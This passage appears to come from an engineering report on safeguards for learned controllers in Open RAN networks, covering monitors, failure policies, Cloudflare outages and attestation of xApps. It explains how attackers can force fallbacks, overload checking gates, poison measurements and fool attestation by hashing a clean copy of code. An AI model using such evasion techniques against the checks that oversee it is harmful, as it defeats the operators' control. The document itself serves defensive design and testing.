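The positions of the counters also matter. When any channel could be corrupt, two counters in adjacent cells tolerated two corrupted channels, but two on opposite sides tolerated only one, because a pattern on this ring can be zero in two opposite cells but not in two neighbouring ones. An operator has to compute the best positions for each network. This is practical at the planning stage, since Al-Eryani's faster method checked a 500-cell network in about three minutes.

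### Reasons to distrust the exact numbers

The increase from two to six comes from a single six-cell ring, and Al-Eryani is more confident in the mechanism than in the numbers. The evidence that a weaker safety condition helps is broader. Across 32 simulated layouts, limiting only the total load raised the number of tolerable channels in 78%, and limiting a single cell did so in 56%. Neither helped when the cells formed a chain.

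The calculation is also very sensitive to errors in the model. Al-Eryani fitted the model to 400 samples of its own simulated data, which gave an error of about 0.14%. The reported tolerance rose from one corrupted channel to three, although the network had not changed. The small error had broken the symmetry of the ring, so the invisible pattern seemed to appear faintly on other channels, where noise would hide it in practice. Counting a pattern as visible only if it exceeds a stated minimum strength corrects this. With a suitable minimum, the fitted model gave the correct answer of one.

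Model errors hurt the attacker too. When the attacker's model was off by 1%, the false readings were no longer consistent with each other, which revealed the attack in 92% of trials. With a 0.5% error, the detection rate fell to 76%. An operator shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance, but that ignorance makes the attack harder than the theorem suggests.

Al-Eryani's model fixes which channels are trusted and assumes that base stations are honest. *Rogue Cell* (2025) tested a case in which a cell misreported its own performance to an xApp that assigns users to cells. On average, the cell received about three and a half times as many users as it should have. A safeguard therefore could not trust a counter inside that cell.

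Many measurements fall between the two categories. The average signal in the opening example is calculated correctly, but from inputs that the attacker partly chose. Al-Eryani therefore suggests limiting how far an attacker can move each channel. The six-cell model could tolerate a shift of about 0.13 in every phone-based channel at once, on a scale where a deviation of 1 means overload. An operator could test this by placing a few phones in poor conditions and measuring how far the cell's figures move.

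The theorem assumes that the attacker always controls the same channels. Al-Eryani warns that an attacker who switches between channels can defeat some systems that withstand an attack on a fixed set of channels.

### Forcing the fallback

A monitor with too few trusted channels can still avoid missing a real danger by computing every state that fits the readings and switching to the fallback if any of them lies beyond the trigger. Without noise, the true state is always among these candidates. In the four-sensor example, the third set of readings fits a load of either 60% or 90%, so the monitor switches.

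The drawback is that the load may have been 60% all along, in which case the attacker has shut down a healthy learned controller just by falsifying two sensors.

Al-Eryani ran several monitors against the same attack on the six-cell model, in which the load really was rising.

| Monitor | Switched to fallback | Largest deviation (overload = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the candidate that the attacker prefers | Never | 52.9 |
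| Switches as soon as the candidates disagree | Step 5 | 0.228 |
| Switches when any candidate passes the trigger | Step 13 | 0.580 |
| The same, but using old estimates | Step 18 | 18.5 |

The third monitor kept the network safe and let the learned controller run for longer than the second did. The fourth failed because it needs several readings to work out a state, and by then the state is out of date. The monitor has to project each candidate state forward to the present before comparing it with the trigger.

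Checking every combination of possibly corrupted channels can also take too long. There are 28 combinations if 2 of 8 channels may be corrupt, but about 848 million if 10 of 40 may be. Al-Eryani says this exhaustive search is too slow for a near-real-time loop, although faster methods exist. With enough trusted counters, the safeguard would not need to search.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, tested the cautious approach on a real drone that had to stay inside a square. The drone's software received two copies of its position, and the team falsified one. An ordinary safety filter let the drone leave the square in three of four attacks. A filter that allowed for every plausible position brought it back and kept it inside, but in one attack the drone stayed away from part of the permitted area. If no command was safe for all the plausible positions, the drone stopped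 and hovered. The second copy was a duplicate of the first, so the experiment didn't test the filter with two independent sensors that naturally disagree.

An attacker who can create enough real load to reach the trigger can force the fallback even if every measurement is accurate, because switching is the correct response to that load. Trusted counters only make the attack harder, since the attacker has to generate traffic instead of false reports. An operator should therefore judge a fallback controller by how well the network would run if an attacker kept that controller active all day.

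Something similar has already happened in aviation. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) interrogates nearby aircraft by radio and orders the pilot to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent. Pilots must obey at once, even if air traffic control has told them otherwise. In early March 2025, aircraft near Washington National Airport received ten false orders, and three abandoned their landings, according to a letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025).

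The cause is disputed. According to the letter, the Federal Aviation Administration traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system, but the agency denied involvement (Flying, *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*). Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Target*, argue that the flight data fits a deliberate attack that simulated a nearby aircraft. On either account, radio signals from outside the aircraft triggered a safeguard whose instructions pilots must follow.

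TCAS doesn't authenticate the replies it receives. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, classifies this flaw as "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision" in its advisory *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. The agency says no mitigation is available but considers an attack outside a laboratory unlikely. It also describes a flaw in some older equipment that lets an attacker pose as a ground station and turn off the avoidance orders.

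### Choosing the sources

Engineers should choose a safeguard's data sources as carefully as its position in the loop. For a cellular network, they can start by listing who can change each input.

| Input | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| A phone's signal report | The phone's owner, by lying or by creating the condition |
| A cell's average over many phones | Anyone with enough phones in the cell, within limits |
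| A base station's count of admitted connections | Phone owners, by making real connections, and anyone who controls the base station |
| An xApp's message about its own behaviour | Anyone who controls the xApp |
| Traffic measured in the core network | Phone owners, by sending real traffic, and anyone who controls the core equipment |

A safeguard needs enough inputs that cannot be falsified by the component it judges. A base station's counters can help check an xApp, but checking the base station itself requires data from elsewhere, such as the core network.

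Comparing messages from several components cannot replace trustworthy measurements, because the components may all be reading false data. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that gives each of five software agents a trust score based on how well its messages match the others'. When one agent was wrong, its score dropped from 1.00 to 0.02. But when an attacker falsified the measurements the agents were reading, their messages still agreed, and no score fell below 0.48 even as the network went far beyond overload.

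Two safeguards that share a sensor can fail together. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) simulated an attack that subtly alters a car's camera images so that the vehicle ahead seems farther away. With automatic emergency braking turned off, 82.6% of attacks caused a collision. Turning the braking on made no difference if it used the same camera. A separate check on acceleration commands was active throughout, but a car can hit the one ahead without exceeding its permitted acceleration.

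Giving the emergency brake its own camera cut the collision rate to 48.7%. The brake activated in every run, but in almost half of them the attack had delayed it until the car no longer had room to stop.

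## When the safeguard is late, overloaded or down, and how to test for it

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights along major roads. Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests a confirmation check before it crosses. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and the late responses added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that taxis froze and caused traffic jams. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo told the fleet to pull over and park, and announced an update to let the cars cross these intersections "more decisively".

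The confirmation check was an inline safeguard, and waiting for it did harm because a stopped car blocks the street. The blackout also created a need for checks at many junctions at once. Suppose a service can answer 100 checks a minute and normally receives 20. If 150 a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 50 a minute. After ten minutes, 500 requests are waiting, and a new one takes five minutes to reach the front. After demand returns to normal, the service still needs more than six minutes to clear the backlog.

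### What to do when no verdict arrives

A verdict is late when the safeguard takes longer than Belter and Głąbowski's inequality allows it. The designer has to decide in advance what happens then.

| Policy | What happens to the action | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | It goes ahead unchecked | Harm is minor or reversible, and stopping the service costs more | Anyone who can disable the safeguard removes the protection |
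| Fail-closed | It does not go ahead | Irreversible actions that can wait, such as payments | Good actions stop too |
| Hold | The last checked setting stays in force | Settings that change slowly, such as a service's share of radio capacity | The setting goes out of date |
| Hand over | The fallback controller chooses another action | Systems that need constant correction, such as vehicles | The fallback may perform worse, and has to be ready |

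Failing closed is usually the cautious choice for a payment, but it can be unsafe for a physical process, which keeps moving when the commands stop. If the control signal is lost, a fuel valve should normally close, while a cooling-water valve should normally open so that the equipment doesn't overheat. The word "closed" is also ambiguous, because a closed valve stops water but a closed switch lets current through. A specification should therefore state the physical result, such as "cooling valve fully open".

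*Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) examines a similar choice for controllers that miss a deadline, between setting the command to zero and holding the previous one. Setting it to zero often suits a robot following a planned path, because the command is only a correction and is close to zero when the robot is on course. Holding the previous command suits a helicopter keeping its altitude in wind, because the wind will probably be much the same in the next cycle and the helicopter will still need to counter it.

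Either choice works only for a limited number of cycles. Suppose a controller halves the error whenever its command arrives, and the error grows by 20% in each cycle without one. After *n* misses and one success, the error has changed by a factor of

1.2ⁿ × 0.5.

With three misses in a row this is 0.86, so the error still shrinks overall. With four it is 1.04, and a loop that kept repeating the pattern would become unstable.

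Most real systems have several quantities that affect each other, so Maggio and colleagues use matrices in place of these two numbers. They consider the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of misses and successes can cause, if the sequence is made up of runs of at most *n* misses, each followed by a success. This rate is called the joint spectral radius, and the loop is stable if it is below 1. Software usually can't find the exact value but can find upper and lower bounds, and an upper bound below 1 is enough to show that the loop is stable.

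A stable loop can still be unsafe. In the example, three misses raise the error to 1.73 times its starting value before the next command arrives. If harm begins at 1.5 times, the loop can tolerate only two misses, even though it would remain stable with three.

The designer also has to decide what to do with a late computation. Stopping it may leave its records half updated, and the next cycle will probably have similar inputs and run late too. Running it alongside the next one adds work to an already overloaded computer. Maggio and colleagues therefore favour letting the late computation finish and skipping the next one during a temporary overload. A gate should use the late verdict to update its records but not to release the old command, which may no longer suit the system.

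### Watchdogs, bypass switches and circuit breakers

These policies need a way to detect that the safeguard has failed. A watchdog is a timer that a working program keeps resetting. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and triggers a restart or a switch to the fallback. The code that does the checking should reset the timer, ideally after it has correctly classified a test message. If a separate part of the program resets the timer, it may keep doing so while the check hangs.

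The reaction window limits the watchdog's timeout. In the earlier example, the queue overflows after 80 ms, and the fallback needs 15 ms to take over and stop the excess traffic. If the monitor could fail at the moment the fault begins, its watchdog must expire within 65 ms. With a reset every 10 ms, a timeout of 50 ms would tolerate four missing resets and still leave 15 ms to spare.

A bypass switch protects a network link from the failure of an inline device. It sends small test packets, called heartbeats, through the device. If they stop coming back, the switch routes traffic around the device. If the switch itself loses power, a relay or an optical switch inside it connects the two sides of the link directly. The link may still drop briefly, and the network can take several seconds to re-establish its connections.

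Bypassing the device makes it fail-open, so an attacker who can crash it can also remove it from the path. Some switches send the bypassed device a copy of the traffic, so it acts as a side-car until it recovers. A returned heartbeat shows only that packets can get through the device. To test whether it still detects attacks, the operator has to send it a harmless message that it should block.

A software circuit breaker stops calls to a component that keeps failing, so the system no longer wastes time waiting for it. OCUDU's breaker opens after eight consecutive faults or missed deadlines. O'Shea and colleagues explain that it then stays open until an operator tests the component. Many other breakers try again automatically after a pause. Manual testing takes longer but prevents a half-broken component from switching on and off repeatedly.

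At 2,000 calls a second, eight misses take only 4 ms. But every success resets the count, so an application that was late in seven of every eight calls would never open the breaker, despite 1,750 misses a second. One that missed a random 10% of its calls would run for about 15 hours on average before eight misses in a row opened the breaker. A second limit on the share of late calls, for example 1% over ten seconds, would catch both.

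OCUDU's breaker disconnects a learned application and leaves the conventional method running, which is safe. If a breaker disconnected only the gate that checks a learned controller, the controller's commands would go out unchecked. The breaker should disconnect the controller too, or at least restrict it to harmless actions.

### The 2019 firewall rule

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors, and its web application firewall inspects requests inline for signs of attack. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) explains how one new firewall rule took the service down for 27 minutes.

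The rule contained a regular expression, a pattern for finding text, that could divide the same text in a huge number of ways, and the software tried them one after another. The rule went out at 13:42 and reached servers worldwide within seconds, where it used up the capacity of the processors that handled web traffic. Traffic fell by 82% at the worst point, according to Cloudflare's first post on the outage.

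The first alert came after three minutes, and by 14:00 engineers had identified the firewall as the cause. At 14:02 they proposed switching it off worldwide, but they couldn't do so until 14:07, partly because the login for their control panel depended on the failed network. Traffic recovered by 14:09. The firewall stayed off until 14:52, so for about 45 minutes the engineers were in effect applying a fail-open policy manually.

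The rule was in "simulate" mode, which records matches but blocks nothing. The servers still had to run it on real traffic, and doing so stopped most requests.

A limit on processor use would have helped, but engineers had removed it by mistake a few weeks earlier while trying to make the firewall use less processing power. The test suite checked whether rules blocked the right requests but didn't measure how long the rules took to run. Cloudflare normally released software in stages, starting with its own employees, but exempted firewall rules so that it could respond quickly to new attacks.

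Afterwards, Cloudflare restored the limit and inspected all 3,868 managed rules by hand. It also planned to introduce timing tests, a pattern-matching engine with guaranteed limits on running time, and staged releases for non-urgent rules.

### The 2025 bot-management file

On 18 November 2025, another inline safeguard, Cloudflare's bot-management module, brought down the company's network. The module uses a learned model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program. It reads a file that lists the model's input features, and Cloudflare was regenerating that file every five minutes.

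Cloudflare (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the module had room for 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the module crashed, and the software that handled web requests returned error pages.

An older version of that software, still serving some customers, didn't crash but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also turned away real visitors. A false score is harder to notice than an error because it looks like a normal verdict. A safeguard should therefore be able to report that it has no verdict, so that the loop can apply its failure policy.

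The first errors appeared between 11:20 and 11:28, and most core traffic was flowing again at 14:30, about three hours later. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) puts it at about two hours and ten minutes. The remaining services recovered by 17:06. Engineers took a while to find the cause because only some of the database servers had the new permissions at first. Good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers suspected an attack.

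Cloudflare stopped producing the file and restored an earlier version. It then set out to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers and to add more switches to turn off individual features.

Such switches need testing too. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare used one to turn off an internal tool for testing firewall rules. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*).

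In 2026, Cloudflare completed a broader set of changes. It now rolls out most internal configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if they cause trouble. If a module can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no good file is available, the module fails open or closed depending on whether reduced protection is better than no service; bot management, for example, fails open. Cloudflare also created backup logins for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised the emergency procedures in April 2026.

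If a safeguard can't load new settings, continuing with the last working file (failing stale) is a sensible first choice, since that file worked a few minutes ago. The old file still needs a time limit, because a month-old bot-detection file could miss many new bots, and a month-old limit on cell load could be dangerous.

### When a side-car goes blind

A side-car that crashes doesn't stop the loop, so users may not notice. Cloudflare's email security failed similarly during the November outage. Mail kept arriving, but the service temporarily lost a source of information about senders' IP addresses and detected spam less accurately.

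A monitor that has stopped working is dangerous because it looks the same as one with nothing to report. Suppose a harmful fault occurs about once a month. If a side-car crashes on Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, the chance of a fault during the outage is about 8%. If a watchdog restarts it within five minutes, the chance is about 1 in 8,600.

A monitor can also miss data while it is running. O'Shea and colleagues tested this with a reader that paused for 5 ms in every eighth slot. Their shared-memory ring counted each lost record, whereas ZeroMQ either queued old records or dropped data silently. An operator needs that count to tell "no fault found" from "no fault found, but 30% of records missing".

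Regular test faults check the whole path from the data source to the alarm. In 2019, Cloudflare's first alert came from an artificial request of this kind. A network operator could insert a labelled test fault into the side-car's copy of the data every minute and require an alarm within the reaction window. If two test faults in a row produce no alarm, the RIC could switch to the fallback until someone repairs the monitor.

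### Making a safeguard do too much work

The 2019 outage was an accident, but it also shows how an attacker could use a few costly inputs to overload a gate. Graham-Cumming works through a simplified version of the faulty pattern. It takes 23 steps to match "x=x", 33 steps with two x's after the equals sign, 45 with three and 555 with twenty. These four figures fit

steps = *n*² + 7*n* + 15,

where *n* is the number of x's after the equals sign. By this formula, 1,000 of them would take about a million steps.

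Suppose a gate needs 50 µs to check an ordinary message and 5 ms to check the most expensive one an attacker can construct. One processor core can then check 20,000 ordinary messages a second but only 200 expensive ones. An attacker can therefore keep the core fully busy by sending 200 expensive messages a second, which is 1% of the message rate the gate can normally handle.

The attacker's gain depends on the failure policy. While overloaded, a fail-open gate lets harmful commands through, and a fail-closed gate stops the service. Handing over to the fallback is often better, but the attacker can then keep the network on the fallback. The gate should therefore limit the work it does for each message and give each xApp its own share of processing time. If ten xApps each get a tenth, one that sends only messages that are slow to check delays its own commands but not the others'.

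Switching to a weaker check under load can be dangerous too. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* proposes different checks for different levels of risk. For a high-risk action, one independent program, called a validator, has to approve the action. If it doesn't respond in time, the system treats the result as uncertain and delays the action, reduces its scope or escalates it. The most critical actions go to three validators by default. If none responds, the system blocks the action and escalates it.

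An unsafe action could be approved when only some validators respond. In the paper's example, an energy-saving application tries to switch off a cell that has no traffic but provides the only emergency coverage in the area. One validator approves because the cell is empty, but two reject the shutdown, so the system blocks it. If too few validators respond in time, however, the procedure falls back to a single validator. If the two that would reject the shutdown are overloaded, the remaining one could approve it. The paper requires escalation when no validators are available to reach a consensus on such actions. Extending that rule to partial failures would keep a single validator from approving the shutdown.

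An attacker can also flood a side-car so that it drops records. Suppose a monitor can process only a fifth of the traffic and picks records at random. If an attack consists of five records and any one of them is enough to detect it, the monitor has a 67% chance of doing so. If the monitor needs all five, the chance falls to about 1 in 3,000. An overloaded monitor that looks for long patterns should therefore drop all records from some users or flows, so that it keeps complete records for the rest.

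### Four stages of testing

A new safeguard can itself cause an outage, so operators should give it authority gradually.

| Stage | Does the loop wait? | Does the verdict take effect? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | No | No | False alarms on real traffic |
| Evaluate | Yes | No | Delay under real load |
| Enforce on a small share | Yes | In a few cells | Effects of blocking and correcting commands |
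| Enforce fully | Yes | Everywhere | Rare faults and full-scale load |

The table describes an inline safeguard. With a side-car, the loop never waits, and evaluating the monitor means running it with its automatic responses turned off.

In OCUDU's evaluation mode for learned schedulers, the base station calls the application for every decision, checks and times the answer, and then discards it. OCUDU also has a "shadow" state, in which an application is loaded and ready but receives no traffic. In other systems, "shadow mode" often means what OCUDU calls evaluation mode, so a team should check what a successful shadow test measured.

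Cloudflare used simulate mode for evaluation, and it still caused an outage. Evaluation should therefore also begin on a small part of the network, with a limit on how long the loop waits for the safeguard. The learned controller needs its existing protection throughout evaluation, because the new safeguard can't stop anything yet.

The small share should consist of whole cells, including busy ones. If the gate checked a random 1% of commands everywhere, unchecked commands would affect the same users and hide the gate's effects. Comparing one week without the gate to the next week with it can also mislead. When O'Shea and colleagues compared radio settings one after another, a control that did nothing came out ahead of both real alternatives. They now alternate the options in a changing order and wait for the network to settle after each switch.

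### What to measure at each stage

A test of tail latency should include the busiest realistic traffic, the other applications on the server and the most expensive inputs the team can construct. It should also make many checks fail at once, because handling the failures can add delay. During Cloudflare's November outage, its debugging tools used so much processor time recording errors that they slowed the network further. The team should report the P99.9 latency and the longest run of late verdicts, because a loop that tolerates two in a row may not tolerate three.

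To measure detection delay, engineers should inject faults at random points in the reporting cycle. If reports arrive every second and every test fault starts just before a report, the measured delay can be almost a second too short. In the first two stages, engineers can inject the faults on a testbed or into a copy of the data, so that no live user depends on a safeguard that can't act yet. The results should list missed faults separately.

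The gate, the watchdog and the breaker can each trip falsely and interrupt good commands. A watchdog that restarts a healthy gate during every nightly backup may be a bigger problem than the gate's own mistakes.

The team should test the loop with the safeguard killed, suspended and slowed down, because each failure affects the loop differently. Killing the process usually closes its connections, so the loop gets an error immediately. Suspending it leaves the connections open, so the loop waits for the full timeout in every cycle until a circuit breaker opens. A slow process may answer on time often enough to keep the breaker closed.

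The team should also test restarting the safeguard under full load. After Cloudflare restored the bot-management file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded its customer dashboard from about 14:40 to 15:30. A gate that restarts with thousands of old commands queued should discard them and start with the current ones.

### How much a clean test proves

O'Shea and colleagues called a learned scheduling module 9,000 times in a development test. P99.9 latency was 3.6 µs, and no call missed the 100 µs deadline. However, at the scheduler's 2,000 calls a second, the test covers only 4.5 seconds of operation. By the 3/*n* rule for tests with no failures, the miss rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,000 at 95% confidence, or about 0.7 missed deadlines a second.

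The team can continue the test after one miss. The 95% limit would rise to about 4.7 divided by the number of calls, so the team would need roughly 14,000 calls in total, with only one miss, to support the same claim of 1 in 3,000.

The same arithmetic applies when a gate is extended from a small share of the network to all of it. Suppose a network issues 10 million good commands a day and the gate checks 1% of them. If the gate has no false trips in a day, it has passed 100,000 good commands, and its false-trip rate could still be as high as 1 in 33,000. Across the whole network, that rate would cause about 300 false trips a day.

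If the loop runs at a steady rate, the team can use running time instead of counting cycles. To show with 95% confidence that misses happen less than once a day on average, the loop has to run for three days of typical operation without a miss. Showing that they happen less than once a year would take three years. For events that rare, engineers should cause a miss themselves, in the busiest hour they can reproduce, and check that the fallback takes over before any harm is done.

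## A worked case: three safeguards in an Open RAN controller

Alimohammadi and colleagues built three safeguards into one near-real-time RIC and timed them separately and then together. Their framework is a good case for applying the whole procedure because it mixes inline and side-car checks, and they report enough measurements to test each choice.

The RIC was FlexRIC, an open-source implementation, and ran on its own server. A second server ran a commercial emulator of base stations and phones. The emulator exchanges E2 messages with the RIC but doesn't model radio propagation or interference. The team ran each experiment ten times.

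An attacker may send the RIC a message that exploits a software bug, falsify the measurements inside a normal message, or tamper with an xApp. The framework has one safeguard for each attack and assumes that nobody has broken into the RIC platform itself.

| Safeguard | Position | Does the loop wait? | Can it stop the first harmful command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2 message inspector | Where messages enter the RIC | Yes | Yes, if it knows the attack |
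| KPM poisoning detector | Between the incoming reports and the database that xApps read | Yes, unless the xApp bypasses the database | Yes, for xApps that wait |
| xApp attestation | The RIC platform, with a small function in each xApp | No | No |

### The message inspector

An E2 message can follow every formatting rule and still contain text that triggers a bug in the program that reads it. The inspector searches each incoming message for known patterns of such text, called signatures. It treats the message as a string of bytes, so it can search before the RIC decodes anything. When it finds a match, a separate mitigation unit drops the message, blocks the sender, reports the attack or does several of these, depending on the operator's policy.

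In the test, the emulator imitated four base-station units with 12 cells. Two of the units were malicious, and half of the messages they sent carried a signature from a set representing 100 known attacks. The inspector caught every message that carried one. A text search should do this when its list contains every pattern in the test, so the 100% detection rate is very little evidence of how the inspector would perform against real attackers, and the running times are more useful.

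| Incoming message | Size | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement report | about 150 bytes | 0.13 ms | 0.68 ms |
| Confirmation of a subscription | 38 bytes | 0.024 ms | 0.037 ms |
| Confirmation that a subscription has ended | 22 bytes | 0.017 ms | 0.044 ms |
| Setup request from a connecting base station | about 25 KB | 17.22 ms | 66.54 ms |

These times are for ten users per cell. In a later test with 500 users, the inspector took 1.52 ms on average and up to 5.91 ms. Even the maximum is negligible in a one-second loop, but it would use more than half of a 10 ms loop.

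Alimohammadi and colleagues leave setup requests out of the loop's timing because base stations send them only when they start or reconnect. This is reasonable if the inspector handles them separately. If all messages share one queue, a measurement report stuck behind a setup request waits 17 ms on average. A compromised base station could then also keep the inspector fully busy with about 58 setup requests a second, so an operator should cap how often each base station may send them. A faster search would also help, and the team suggests the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which looks for all the patterns in a single pass, if the list grows or messages get longer.

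An attacker can evade the inspector by rewriting the harmful text so it no longer matches a signature. A learned detector might recognise the rewritten text, but Alimohammadi and colleagues expect the detector to be slower, partly because it would have to run after decoding.

### Checking the order of messages

Some attacks contain no suspicious text. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite one in which a base station disrupts the RIC by repeatedly sending its confirmation of a subscription. Each copy may be an ordinary message, so a signature search would not detect it.

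A detector by Hung, Tseng and Cheng (2025) models the E2 exchange as a finite-state machine, which lists the possible stages of the exchange and the messages allowed at each stage. For example, after the RIC requests a subscription, the first confirmation is valid, but a second is invalid because the request is no longer open.

The state machine describes correct behaviour, so it can catch a new attack that breaks the sequence. It would miss harmful text in a message that arrives at the right moment, which the inspector might catch, so the two checks are worth combining. Neither can detect a false throughput figure. The state machine also has to identify each message's type and track the stage of every connection, so an operator would need to time it on the same traffic before making the loop wait for it.

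### The poisoning detector

False measurements do harm by causing bad decisions. Suppose an xApp gives each user one block of radio capacity per 2 Mbit/s of traffic. A user with 20 Mbit/s should get 10 blocks, but if an attacker inflates the reported traffic by half, the user gets 15, at other users' expense. In *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025) introduced the attack with a similar allocation rule. They rated the danger highest for traffic steering, where false readings can trigger bad handovers, and for energy saving, where an xApp could switch off cells that people are using.

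The detector in the newer framework is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent neural network that carries information forward from one record to the next. It examines each user's last ten records, which contain throughput, radio blocks and packets per second for both uplink and downlink. Records that look normal go into a shared database that other xApps read. Suspicious records go to a mitigation unit, which dropped them in the experiments.

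The detector runs as a separate xApp, and Alimohammadi and colleagues describe its access to the data as "non-intrusive". But suspending it would stop new records from reaching the database, so it is an inline safeguard for every xApp that depends on those records. The operator has to decide how old a record can be before those xApps stop using it. Reports come once a second, so the operator also needs a rule for phones that have just connected and don't yet have ten seconds of history.

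The team emulated 50 users on three base stations. The simulated attacker replaced some users' readings with random values whose average and variability were 1.2 to 1.5 times normal.

| Amplification | Poisoned records caught | Good records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 98.29% | 0.01% |
| 1.3 | 97.99% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 99.40% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 99.00% | 0.01% |

With 500 users each sending one report a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% means about 4,300 wrongly flagged records a day, or one every 20 seconds. Dropping such a record does little harm, since the xApp can use that user's previous one. But the framework's example policy also blocks the whole base station when a reading deviates greatly. If one false alarm in a thousand involved a deviation that large, the RIC would cut off a healthy base station about four times a day. Blocking should require repeated alarms from several users.

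The detection rates are probably too optimistic for real attacks, because the detector learned from examples of the same kind of attack that it faced in the test. The random values may also have been easy to recognise because they were independent of each other and jumped around, whereas a download running at 20 Mbit/s will probably run at a similar speed a second later. An attacker who multiplied each true reading by 1.3 would preserve this natural pattern, and the experiments did not include such an attack. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that the detector may overlook slow, stealthy changes. The detector also can't be expected to catch truthful reports of bad conditions that an attacker has created.

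The false-alarm rate is likely to be higher in a real network, because the emulated measurements contained no radio noise. For example, a phone that enters a lift may produce a sudden change that looks like poisoning.

### Comparing the two poisoning studies

Detection rates in *KPI Poisoning* ranged from 62% to 99%, rising with the number of records the network examined and the size of the falsification. The newer framework always uses ten records, which the team considered the best compromise between accuracy and computing time.

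The older detector's 40 to 50 ms per detection and the newer one's 0.15 ms per record are not directly comparable. The first is the time to process an input and return an answer. The second is an average over many records processed in batches, so an xApp that needs data on 500 users waits much longer than 0.15 ms. The new network is also smaller, with 131,076 adjustable weights compared with about 520,000 implied by the old one's layer sizes.

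*KPI Poisoning* describes 40 to 50 ms as well within the near-real-time range of 10 ms to 1 s. That delay fits easily in a one-second loop, but a 10 ms loop would make four or five decisions before the answer came.

The older design labelled each message as benign or poisoned and left each xApp to decide what to do, whereas the newer one removes the poisoned record. Removal is safer when third parties write the xApps, because the operator can't be sure that every xApp will act on the label.

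### Attestation and its five-second gap

Attestation compares a hash (a short fingerprint) of the xApp's memory with one from a trusted copy. A small function inside the xApp, the attester, computes the hash using a new random number from the RIC each time, so a tampered xApp can't send back an old hash.

To test this, Alimohammadi and colleagues injected code into the memory of a running xApp, and attestation detected it every time. A check took about 0.67 ms per megabyte, or roughly 6 ms for an 8.5 MB xApp and 11 ms for a 16 MB one. The first check of each took longer, 22 ms and 38 ms, because the RIC had to load the trusted copy from disk.

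The team ran a check every five seconds. If an attacker changes the xApp just after one, the next comes almost five seconds later.

| Loop period | Decisions in five seconds |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 |
| 100 ms | 50 |
| 10 ms | 500 |

All of these decisions could be harmful, and attestation can't recall them. It can only lead the RIC to revoke the xApp's rights or block it afterwards.

The gap between checks could be much shorter. Checking the smaller xApp takes 6 ms, so doing it every second would use about 0.6% of one processor core's time and reduce the number of decisions made between checks from 50 to 10. The RIC should also vary the interval, because an attacker who knows the schedule could restore the original code just before each check.

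The main weakness is that the attester sits inside the program it checks, and more frequent checks would not fix this. An attacker who controls the xApp can keep a clean copy of the code in memory, have the attester hash that copy, and run the malicious code elsewhere. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this. Security hardware could provide stronger evidence, but they don't rely on it because Open RAN software runs on many kinds of cloud equipment. They suggest also monitoring the xApp's behaviour, which would add complexity and could cause false alarms.

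*rApp/xApp Attestation* (Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the slower applications on the non-real-time RIC. The researchers found no O-RAN specification that requires such a check while an application is running. Their prototype answered in under 40 ms with several hash functions, although the function that responds is still part of the application. They also propose graded responses, in which the RIC might remove a suspicious xApp from the control loop but keep observing it, restrict its rights, quarantine it for another check, or shut it down. An operator could also treat unusually slow answers as suspicious, which might expose an xApp that needs extra time to fake one.

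### How far the 80 ms result extends

Alimohammadi and colleagues report that the framework adds less than 80 ms for 500 users. They measured this with an xApp that detects storms of handovers caused by radio units switching on and off. The xApp ran once a second and read its measurements from the checked database. The table gives mean times, with the maximum in brackets.

| | 50 users | 500 users |
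|---|---|---|
| Message inspector | 0.13 ms (0.62) | 1.52 ms (5.91) |
| Poisoning detector | 7.10 ms (7.72) | 74.17 ms (78.36) |
| Added wait before the xApp gets its data | 7.31 ms (8.12) | 76.74 ms (79.47) |

The team left attestation out because it runs outside the loop, and saw no meaningful difference in performance when they switched it on.

This is a good result for a one-second loop, because the xApp starts its work up to 80 ms later, in time it would otherwise have spent idle, and still makes one decision a second. The maximum comes from 1,000 loops, so by the 3/*n* rule, a longer wait could still occur about once every five and a half minutes. The low variation in times is reassuring, but the server was dedicated to the RIC and its xApps, and a shared server could have a worse tail.

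The result doesn't carry over to faster loops. The detector's time grows almost in proportion to the number of users, at 0.142 ms per user with 50 users and 0.148 ms with 500. The next table extrapolates from the 0.148 ms figure to cases that nobody measured, on the assumption that reports arrive once per loop.

| Loop period | Users whose records would fill the whole period | Users whose records would fill 30% of it |
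|---|---|---|
| 1 s | about 6,700 | about 2,000 |
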